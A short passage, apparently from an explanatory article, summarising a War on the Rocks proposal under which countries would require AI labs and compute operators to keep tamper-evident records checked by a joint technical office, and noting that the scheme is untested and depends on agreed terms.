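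War on the Rocks, a defense and foreign policy publication, ran a more ambitious proposal for countries that agree to warn each other. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A jointly run technical office would check the records against computer chip inventories and other monitoring data, and could ask for controlled access if something looked wrong. The countries would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

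The proposal would address the suspicion that a rival has invented or selected its evidence, but it is untested. It also assumes that the countries can agree on terms. If they can't, each could believe the other's warning and still keep building.
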